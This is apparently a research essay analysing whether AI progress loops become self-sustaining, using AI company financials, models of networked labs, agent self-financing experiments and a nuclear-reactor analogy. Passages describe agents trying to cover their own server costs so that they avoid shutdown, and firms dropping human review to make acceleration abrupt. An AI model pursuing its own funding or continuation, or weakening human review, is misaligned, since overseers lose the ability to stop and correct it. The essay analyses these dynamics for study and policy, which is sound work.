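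But Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its $8.95 billion computing bill on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Claude's use inside the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that, with all costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. That gives a gain of 0.92.

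The average covers large changes from quarter to quarter. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives operating results for the second and third quarters, and Sacra, a research firm, gives revenue for all three. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives Anthropic's own ratio of revenue to computing costs in the second quarter, 2.08, which determines the computing costs of the first two quarters. The third-quarter cost can be calculated from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which reports that computing costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from a year earlier.

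| 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of computing | Gain | Gain without share-based pay and donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | −$1.67bn | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| April to June | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | +$0.97bn | 2.08 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| July to September | $16.96bn | $9.8bn | −$0.57bn | 1.73 | 0.94 | 1.3 |

The gain passed one in the spring and fell back in the summer. Anthropic blames the summer loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. It bought about $5 billion of short-notice computing, roughly half of the quarter's total. It also took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations.

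The last column leaves out that charge and the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay, since neither uses cash. Leaving out the shares is debatable. Employees accept shares because investors expect them to be valuable, so the company is in effect paying its staff with investors' money. If the shares lost their value, it would have to pay more in cash and would have less for computing.

The answer also depends on how long spending on computing takes to bring in revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic had about $9.2 billion for computing after paying its other costs. That was 0.94 times what it spent on computing that quarter and 1.66 times what it spent the quarter before. If the typical delay is three months, the gain was 1.66, and Anthropic could have raised its computing spending by two-thirds from its own earnings. Serving customers brings in revenue almost at once and training does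 so later, so the true gain is probably between 0.94 and 1.66.

### OpenAI is further from the threshold

OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from press reports. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. It relies on reports, one from an unnamed source, of a presentation to investors. The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

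These reports don't include OpenAI's spending on computing, but they set an upper limit on its gain. If a company loses money, its gain is at most its revenue divided by its total costs, and equals that only if all its costs are for computing. OpenAI's gain was therefore at most 0.48, or 0.43 if the Financial Times is right.

OpenAI and Anthropic started with similar ceilings in 2025. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its ceiling was therefore 0.38. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so its ceiling was 0.36.

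OpenAI doesn't seem to expect to break even soon. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the company's finances, who expect it to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If all of this is right, the ceiling on its gain rises from about 0.44 in 2026 to 0.72 in 2027, and OpenAI would still depend on investors.

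### Investors respond to the loop they pay for

Investors add outside money to the loop in which AI revenue pays for more computing. They often give more to a company that is growing, so this outside input partly depends on the loop's output.

If investors add 50 cents for each dollar that the company with a gain of 0.6 spent on computing the year before, its spending goes from $100 million to $110 million to $121 million, the same as for a company with a gain of 1.1 and no investors. Nobody could distinguish the two companies by their spending alone. If the investors then leave, the first company's spending falls to $73 million and then $44 million, while the second company's keeps growing.

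The operator in the last section, who launched more AI copies because the existing ones were profitable, counted as part of the loop, but investors are better left out. They pay for revenue they expect in the future, and they can change their minds without any change in what the computing earns today. In October 2026, OpenAI gave its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) as about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. If the gain included investors' response, a correction like this could lower it.

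A company's own expectations of demand also affect the gain. Anthropic buys much of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. When customers wanted more of Claude than it had planned for, revenue rose while computing costs stayed nearly fixed, so Anthropic earned more per dollar of computing. If it had overestimated demand, the same models would have produced a much lower gain.

Anthropic is now planning for far more revenue and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing. About $70 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion, too little to cover even that, let alone salaries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic needs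 annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would pass an annual rate of $200 billion within three more quarters. But growth is already slowing, down from 144 percent in the quarter before.

A large cash reserve can hide a low gain for years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its share sale in November 2026 then brought in about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Even if its gain fell well below one, Anthropic could keep increasing its computing for a long time.

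Some of the investors are also suppliers. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) describes a separate $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares to companies that include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. When Amazon's investment comes back as payment for computing, the two companies together are no richer. The payment counts as revenue for Amazon, but it isn't evidence that anyone else wants to pay for AI.

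Reported net losses are also a poor guide to the gain. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came mainly from a rise in the company's own valuation. Some investors held notes that they could exchange for shares, so the notes became more valuable as the valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for the company.

### Breaking even by cutting research

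Anthropic could have raised its gain from 0.92 to 2.7 in the first half of 2026 by stopping its research, even though its models would have been no better at earning money. Without the $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal use, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion on $3 billion of computing.

Anthropic's gain of 2.7 probably wouldn't have lasted if it had stopped releasing models. Models released within the previous six months brought in over 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). If its revenue halved every six months without new releases, Anthropic would earn $8.1 billion in the next half-year, while its costs other than computing were already about $8 billion. Almost nothing would remain for computing, and the gain would fall to nearly zero unless Anthropic also dismissed much of its staff.

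This assumes that rivals keep releasing better models. If every company stopped training, customers would have nothing better to switch to, and the existing models might earn money for years. Competition therefore makes research a running cost. A company that has to keep replacing its models to keep its customers should count that cost in its gain, much as a taxi firm counts the cost of new cars.

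OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of Anthropic's research and development as a cost of serving customers lowers the share of revenue left after those costs from 85 percent to about 56 percent. The choice of half is arbitrary. Nobody knows the right fraction, because the same training run both replaces an old model and produces a more capable one.

AI companies therefore have two break-even points. A company that covers only its serving costs could keep today's models running without investors, at least for a while, and one that also covers its research costs could keep building better models. The second point matters more for AI progress, partly because revenue spent on research feeds the research loop, a link that Cunningham and colleagues include in their models.

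### Agents that have to earn their keep

The same question applies to a single AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Its gain is what it earns, after costs such as inventory, divided by the cost of its computing. An agent with a gain above one could pay for its server indefinitely, which would remove one reason a copy shuts down.

Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can run a business at all. In 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model failed badly in some runs, for example by misreading a delivery date and never recovering.

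A run used more than 20 million tokens, which would have cost between $60 and $300 at Anthropic's prices. A profit of $1,700 would easily cover that, but the profit is simulated, and so are the customers, who buy drinks according to a formula.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Its gain was negative because it lost money even before paying for any computing. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the business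 mostly stopped losing money.

In 2026, several people gave AI agents a small sum and told them to cover their own costs. The post *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude that had a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency. It earned nothing in 12 days. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) describes another agent that had $600 and 27 days to support itself. In its first four days, it submitted four pieces of code for rewards worth up to $375, but the project disappeared from the web before paying. It also made four bids on a marketplace for AI agents, but still had no revenue.

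The most useful of these reports is *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, because it gives both earnings and costs. The developer gave an agent $21.50 in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and after a month it had $22.61. Its server cost roughly $10 a day, so it earned $1.11 against costs of about $300, a gain of 0.004. (The developer puts the shortfall at about 125 times, but these numbers imply about 270.)

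One agent did much better. *I gave my AI agent $50 and told it to buy its own computer* reports that the agent bought the computer, largely by selling a document for which buyers chose their own price. Most paid well above the minimum, and the agent's developer thinks they were supporting the experiment rather than buying the document. People might pay once to see an AI agent buy its own computer, but they are unlikely to do so every month. The accounts also leave out the labour of the developer, who approved or rejected the agent's ideas and did much of the technical work of connecting its tools.

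All four reports come from the people or accounts running the agents, and nobody has checked them. The experiments were also tiny, and some used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Even so, a gain of 0.004 is so far below one that errors in the reports hardly matter.

Anthropic's gain is near one, yet agents built on similar models earn almost nothing. Anthropic's customers bring their own problems to Claude, explain what they want and check the result. An agent that works alone has to find someone with a problem and persuade them to trust it. Three hundred dollars is only a few hours' pay for a skilled programmer, so the agents probably struggle more to find paid work than to do it. If so, an agent's gain could rise a lot without a better model, for instance if companies got used to hiring agents directly.

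### Do human customers leave the loop open?

Nearly all the money in these examples comes from people who decide whether to pay. It seems wrong to call AI self-financing if its income stops as soon as those people lose interest.

We call an epidemic self-sustaining when each case leads to more than one other, even though it also depends on people the virus did not create. The new cases count because the old ones caused them. Similarly, a customer who pays for a working computer program is responding to what the computing produced, so the payment is part of the loop. Someone who buys a document to help an experiment succeed is responding to something else and is closer to an investor.

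Customers can still lower the gain without any change in the AI. Meta and Microsoft, both large customers of Anthropic, have been pushing their staff to use in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Other companies have capped their engineers' spending on AI. Competition also lowers prices, and Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

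Some customers may also be paying with investors' money. If a start-up pays for Claude out of its venture capital, the payments look like ordinary revenue in Anthropic's accounts, but they will stop when investors stop funding the start-up. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) raises a similar question about other AI developers who buy Claude's answers to train their own models, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from them. The gain in the table is too high to the extent that such customers depend on investment.

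Removing people from the loop entirely would not make it self-financing. Suppose 100 agents with $100 each trade only with one another, and each pays $10 a day for its server. Trade only moves money between the agents, so it adds nothing to the group's $10,000. The servers cost $1,000 a day in total, so the money runs out after ten days, however good the agents are at business. To last longer, the agents would have to sell something to people or companies outside the group, or own the machines and power stations they now pay for.

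## Can loops that each fall short of one pass it together?

A laboratory still has its research method after a rival copies it, whereas an agent that pays another no longer has the money. Laboratories that learn from one another can therefore have a joint gain above one even if each would have a gain below one working alone.

Take two laboratories, A and B, with hypothetical numbers. Over one development cycle, an improvement at either laboratory leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 of one at the other. If A were alone, the follow-up to a single improvement would shrink from 0.7 to 0.49 to 0.34. With B it grows:

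| Cycle | Improvements at A | Improvements at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

An improvement in either loop produces 0.7 of an improvement in the same loop and 0.4 in the other, so the total grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. After 25 cycles, one improvement has become almost eleven. If A ran alone, only about a ten-thousandth of an improvement would be left.

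### Finding the joint gain

The numbers in the example form a matrix, a grid showing how strongly improvements at A and B amplify themselves and each other. Some mixes of improvements keep their proportions from one cycle to the next, and the factor by which such a mix grows each cycle is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The largest eigenvalue is the joint gain, and here it belongs to the mix that is half at A and half at B. Other starting mixes drift towards this one, as when A's lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.03.

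West Nile virus is an extreme case. It spreads between birds and mosquitoes but seldom from bird to bird or mosquito to mosquito, so each group alone has a gain near zero. If each infected bird infects three mosquitoes on average, and each infected mosquito infects an average of 0.5 birds, then each infected bird leads to 1.5 more infected birds, and the outbreak grows.

The same reasoning works for laboratories. With an internal gain of 0.7, A turns one improvement into 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 in total. Each of these sends 0.4 to B, so B receives 1.33. B amplifies them by 3.33 as well and sends 0.4 of each back, so A receives 1.78 improvements for the one it started with. In general, the number that comes back is

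(a × b)/((1 − g_A) × (1 − g_B)),

where g_A and g_B are the internal gains and a and b are the transfers in the two directions. If both internal gains are below one, the joint gain passes one when the product of the transfers exceeds the product of the two shortfalls. In the example, 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09.

Transfer must run in both directions to raise the joint gain. If B copies everything A does but A learns nothing from B, the product of the two transfers is zero and the joint gain stays at 0.7. The transfer in one direction can be small, however. Transfers of 1.6 one way and 0.1 the other give the same joint gain of 1.1 as 0.4 both ways.

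Many weak links between loops can also raise their joint gain above one. If ten laboratories each have an internal gain of 0.5 and each pass 0.06 to every other, their joint gain is 0.5 + 9 × 0.06 = 1.04.

### Networks of laboratories

Burtsev proves that a network of any number of research groups can amplify small gains even if no group would do so alone. The proof uses a version of his model in which improvements take effect without delay. He writes that improvements can spread between laboratories because they watch their competitors, reuse software, recruit from the same pool of researchers and sometimes use the same AI models.

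Burtsev also simulates three networks to show how much their structure could matter. Capability in the simulations runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the limit of the current research paradigm. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad competence, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much stronger one, at 0.8.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
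|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem that shares a lot | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition between blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed scenario, the leading laboratory starts with a gain of exactly one. In the open ecosystem, every member starts below one, puts in less effort than that laboratory and waits longer for improvements to take effect. The ecosystem still gets from AGI to ASI in less than half the time, because its members build on one another's improvements. In the global scenario, each bloc starts below one, but their joint gain starts at about 1.15.

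Burtsev chose all these values, including the strength of the transfers, to illustrate the mechanism, so the years are not forecasts. The simulations show that openness can matter more than effort. Whether it does in practice depends on how much laboratories learn from one another.

Counting the methods B borrows from A would overstate how much A helps B. Suppose B adopts a training method from A that B's own researchers would have found a month later. The transfer saves B a month of work on one problem, which is worth much less than a discovery B would never have made.

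### Chips, revenue and research together

Different kinds of research can help each other in the same way. Better AI software could help engineers design better chips, and those chips let companies run more experiments and find better software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research as a network of sectors that raise one another's productivity. They add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more investment.

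Feedback loops together produce self-sustaining acceleration when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI with a matrix that covers five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and computing for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly addition to one stock rises when that stock or another rises by one percent.

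Suppose a one percent improvement in software raises further software improvements by 0.8 percent and chip improvements by 0.3 percent, while a one percent improvement in chips raises further chip improvements by 0.6 percent and software improvements by 0.3 percent. Neither sector accelerates alone, because software falls short of one by 0.2 and chips by 0.4. Together they pass the threshold if the product of their effects on each other exceeds the product of these shortfalls. The products here are 0.09 and 0.08, so the pair just passes, with a largest eigenvalue of 1.02.

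In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' finding about bottlenecks concerns fast automation of both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. The combined loop would also be slower than a software-only loop, because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

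Cunningham and colleagues work out the eigenvalue condition for the case where AI revenue pays for computing and data. The condition then adds up three channels, and progress accelerates by itself if the total is above one.

| Channel | How it works | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms | The return to research and the pass-through |
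| Revenue spent on training | More capable AI earns more, which buys training compute and data for a still more capable model | How revenue responds to capability, and how capability responds to training compute and to data |
| Revenue spent on research | More capable AI earns more, which buys computing for experiments and for running AI researchers | How revenue responds to capability, and how discoveries respond to each kind of computing |

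Estimating the two revenue channels requires five elasticities beyond those of the research loop. The effect of training compute on capability is fairly well known, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers. AI companies' revenue has generally grown about threefold a year, but some of that growth might have come from better marketing or customers taking time to find uses for older models. Cunningham and colleagues leave an estimate of the total to future work.

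A rough calculation shows how much the revenue channels could matter. Suppose one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings a company 5 percent more revenue, which buys 5 percent more computing of every kind. Suppose also that computing for experiments and for running AI researchers accounts for half of the research budget. Both figures are guesses. With the values for the research loop used earlier, including a return to research of one, each extra point then leads to further points through three routes:

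- The research loop adds 0.56 points if AI has made researchers four times as productive.
- Five percent more training compute adds 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33 points.
- Five percent more research computing raises research effort by about 2.5 percent, and in the end efficiency by the same amount, which adds about 0.16 points.

The total is 1.05, so the loops together pass a threshold that none of them reaches alone. If AI has made researchers only twice as productive, the research loop adds 0.28 and the total is 0.77.

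The dollar gains from the previous section, such as Anthropic's 0.94 for the third quarter, can't replace the revenue channels in the sum. A dollar gain compares what a company earns with what it spends, while the sum needs the percentage by which spending rises when capability does. That percentage can be high even for a company that loses money.

Investors connect the two, though. Cunningham and colleagues assume that one percent more revenue buys one percent more computing and data. If half of a company's budget comes from investors who give a fixed amount, one percent more revenue raises the budget by only half a percent. The contribution of each revenue channel then halves, and the total falls from 1.05 to about 0.81. The total would stay above one only if investors gave more as revenue rose, which would make their decisions part of the loop.

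### When a strong loop cannot make up for a weak one

Adding up the channels' contributions makes sense when each channel can raise capability without the others. It fails when progress needs two things at once, as in the model that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies to AI research with human staff and computing held fixed.

Tadepalli distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, vast numbers of automated researchers end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, with less computing for each. Research effort grows only as fast as whichever improves more slowly, so an acceleration requires the return on each to exceed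 one.

The central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and that of the return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The high return on capability does not offset a low return on efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws.

Extra chips would help where the model is weakest, because they supply more AI research labour just as better efficiency does. If a company could buy 0.2 percent more chips for every one percent gain in efficiency, the efficiency return would rise from 1.07 to about 1.28. Tadepalli leaves this out because the supply of computing is unlikely to respond within the short period in which people worry about an explosion.

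That assumption fits the world better than it fits one company. Anthropic probably got much of the computing power it added on short notice by outbidding other customers, since new chip factories take years to build. Those purchases raised Anthropic's stock of computing power much more than the world's.

### Whose gain should a line apply to?

Suppose a rule requires any laboratory whose research loop reaches a gain of one to stop and ask for permission before continuing. Laboratories A and B could both comply, each with a gain of 0.7, while their joint gain was 1.1. This could happen without either laboratory hiding anything or knowing that their work formed a joint loop.

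A test of one company can also overstate the strength of the sector's loop when companies compete for the same customers and chips. Suppose 4 of the 5 percent in extra revenue from a better model come from customers who leave a rival. If every company improves by one point, the sector's revenue rises by only one percent. The revenue channels then add about 0.10 points instead of 0.49, and the total for the sector is 0.66.

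Existing estimates already mix figures for a single company with figures for the whole field. Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research from progress across the field, but the fourfold productivity increase is reported by Anthropic's staff. The resulting gain of 0.56 is for a field in which every company gets as much help from AI as those employees report. If half of the discoveries that Anthropic uses come from elsewhere, its own loop has a gain of 0.28.

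Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how the companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. These reports would help estimate each company's internal gain. To calculate the joint gain, a regulator would also need to know how much of each company's progress came from another company's papers, software, published models or former staff.

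Even with those figures, it would not be obvious who should act. In the example, A and B could bring the joint gain down to one by each cutting their transfers from 0.4 to 0.3, or by each lowering their internal gain from 0.7 to 0.6. A could also do it alone by reducing its internal gain to about 0.47, while B changed nothing.

The threshold is one for any group of loops, but someone has to choose which loops to include. If the loops only help each other, including another can raise the joint gain but never lower it, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold would argue for including as few as possible. Including the whole world economy would not help identify a break in AI progress, because the world economy has no outside investors and its growth has been self-sustaining for centuries.

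One way to choose which links to include is by speed. A government worried about the next two years could include every link likely to take effect in that time. That would cover rival laboratories, whose researchers read one another's papers within days, and any extra computing the sector as a whole could buy, but not most of the output of chip factories that nobody has started to build. The two-year cutoff is itself arbitrary, and a government that chose five years would have to include many of those factories.

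## Would the crossing be sudden, and would it last?

The most serious objection to calling a gain of one a natural break is that the growth rate passes smoothly through that threshold. If a laboratory's research loop crossed it on a Tuesday, progress on Wednesday would be almost exactly as fast as it was on Monday, and nobody would notice.

Burtsev's model gives an idea of how smooth the passage would be. Close to the threshold, a small head start grows each year at a rate of about

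vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ),

where R is the reproduction number of AI research and τ (tau) is the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. The product vσ, the speed of progress multiplied by the frontier hardening, is the rate at which research gets harder. If vσ is 1 a year, research without any help from AI would become about 63 percent less productive over a year.

With that value, a delay of half a year and an R of 1.1, the head start grows by about 6.5 percent a year and takes about 11 years to double. With an R of 0.9, it shrinks by about 7 percent a year and takes 10 years to halve. A laboratory that starts 1 percent ahead of its rival is 1.07 percent ahead after a year in the first case and 0.93 percent ahead in the second. No existing test of AI models could detect a difference that small.

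Increasing vσ tenfold shortens the head start's doubling time to about four and a half years. However fast research gets, the doubling time can't fall below 3.6 years while R stays at 1.1 and each improvement takes six months to feed back.

The automation of research is likely to be gradual too. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that it probably won't "happen" in one recognisable event, and that most of it will take place out of public view.

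Anthropic has already had trouble judging whether it has met a threshold that should be easier to detect than the start of a self-sustaining loop. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it meets when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

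*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July 2026. People would probably argue for longer about whether the feedback loop's gain had crossed the self-sustaining threshold, because the gain has to be inferred, while speed can be observed.

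### The difference appears later

A defender of the threshold can accept all of this, because the claim is about the long-run outcome, not how fast progress is at the crossing.

The strength of this reply depends on how soon the long run arrives. In the earlier example of AI copies, a gain of 0.9 led to about two copies within 50 generations of the last launch, while a gain of 1.1 led to about 72,000. If each copy needs five days to start a successor, 50 generations take about eight months, which is probably too soon for much else to have changed.

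In the research loop, R won't stay at 1.1 for the 11 years it would take a head start to double, because AI systems will improve and research will get harder. So the eventual outcome depends mostly on how R changes after it passes one, and knowing when it passed one doesn't help much in predicting that.

The gain of Anthropic's revenue loop rose above one in the spring of 2026 but fell back below one in the summer. The fall made no practical difference because the company had enough money from investors.

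### Late neutrons and a second threshold

A nuclear reactor also passes smoothly through a gain of one, but it has a second, far more abrupt threshold at a slightly higher gain.

When a uranium nucleus splits, more than 99 percent of the neutrons it releases, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. The remaining 0.65 percent or so come from fragments of the nucleus that decay later, on average about 13 seconds after the split. In a reactor built from graphite blocks, the time from one split to the next is roughly a thousandth of a second for prompt neutrons. The few late neutrons take so much longer that they raise the average to nearly a tenth of a second.

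Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor this way in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled about every two minutes. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the count would have doubled about every second. Fermi had plenty of time to watch the instruments, and he shut the reactor down after a few minutes at half a watt.

The late neutrons give operators this time only while the reactor needs them to sustain the reaction. At k = 1.0006, each prompt neutron leads to only 0.994 prompt neutrons in the next generation, so the reaction can't grow until the late neutrons arrive. At k = 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Raising k from 1.0006 to 1.01, an increase of less than one percent, would have made the neutron count in Fermi's reactor double about five times a second, shortening the doubling time about 600-fold.

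In a 2008 book chapter, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI to Fermi's reactor. The physicists added layers of uranium and graphite steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed when k, the average number of further fissions each fission triggers, passed one. Yudkowsky argued that AI could make a similar leap after steady progress, because there is a huge difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006.

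He is right about the difference over thousands of generations. But when Fermi's reactor passed a multiplication factor of one, its reaction rate began to double every two minutes, and it would have jumped only past the second threshold. This raises the question of whether AI research has anything that works like delayed neutrons.

Cutting back human review is an obvious way for the crossing to happen suddenly. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements on average. AI agents complete 0.8 of them on their own within a day, and the other 0.3 wait 90 days for people to check the work and train a new model. The fast part of the loop can't sustain itself, so the pace of improvement doubles only about every five months. If the company then lets its agents skip most of the checking, 1.05 improvements might follow within a day and 0.05 after 90 days. Each improvement still leads to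 1.1 more, but the pace now doubles every two weeks.

In this example, the dangerous change is removing the delay, which a company could do in an afternoon without a better model or any change in gain.

AI research still seems to depend on people. METR found that Anthropic's researchers remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants, though The Indian Express quotes it as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Employees who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. The models were improving only 1.9 times as fast. Exaggeration probably explains some of that gap, and work waiting for slower steps could explain some too.

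The comparison with late neutrons fails in several ways, most of which make AI harder to steer than a reactor. Companies can shorten their reviews at any time to get ahead of competitors, but reactor operators cannot reduce the share of late neutrons, which is fixed by nuclear physics. Operators also know k to several decimal places and can lower it in seconds by inserting control rods.

However, review reduces the gain as well as slowing the loop, because reviewers reject some of the work, whereas a late neutron is as good at splitting nuclei as a prompt one. A laboratory that gave up review might therefore raise its gain above one at the same moment as it lost the delay. The gain might instead fall if the unreviewed work were bad enough.

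Some parts of the loop would be slow even without people. According to Ord, a trip round the loop might take seconds if an AI system only improves the software around a model, months if it improves how a company trains models, and decades if it invents a successor to today's chip-making machines. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. If so, the quick part of the loop would stay subcritical even without reviewers, and training runs would limit the speed of growth as late neutrons do in a reactor.

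### Crossings that fade

Burtsev assumes that research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current research paradigm, so R always eventually falls below one in his simulations. He varies only the recursive gain, a, which is the strength of the feedback before any losses. The capability scale is the one he uses for his networks of laboratories, with AGI at 0.5, ASI at 0.8 and the limit at 1. The highest R and the point where it drops back below one follow from his equations.

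| Scenario | a | Highest R | Capability where R falls back below one | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | Never above one | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | Never above one | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

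Burtsev chose the no-feedback case so that AGI arrives in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and had no data for setting the parameter *a*.

In the scenario with weak supercriticality, R rises above one and falls back below it well before AGI. AGI still arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback, but the crossing accounts for little of that gain. If a is 2.7 instead of 3, R never rises above 0.95. With the same equations (leaving out the half-year delay, which matters little here), AGI then arrives only about nine months later and ASI about three years later. When a limit is close enough to end the crossing soon, it makes little difference whether the loop just reaches the threshold or just misses it.

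With a at 6 or 15, the loop stays supercritical for most or all of the way from AGI to ASI, and the time between them falls from 72 years to less than three. Even then, the effect depends on how far R rises and for how long. Burtsev adds that a scientific breakthrough could move the limit outwards and raise R again, so there might be several separate episodes.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post, argues more broadly that positive feedback always meets a limit. Smartphone sales, for example, grew explosively from 2010 until around 2015, when most people who wanted a smartphone had one. The post also points out that the Earth still exists in its present form, so no feedback loop in its history has escaped all limits.

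Although this is a good reason to expect a loop to stop, it is a weak reason to expect it to stop early. The chain reaction in the Hiroshima bomb lasted about a millionth of a second and split less than two percent of the uranium before the explosion blew it apart. Researchers at Forethought guess that after full automation AI software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reached its limits, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. At eight times that rate, a company would make 6 years' worth of progress in nine months and 16 years' worth in two years.

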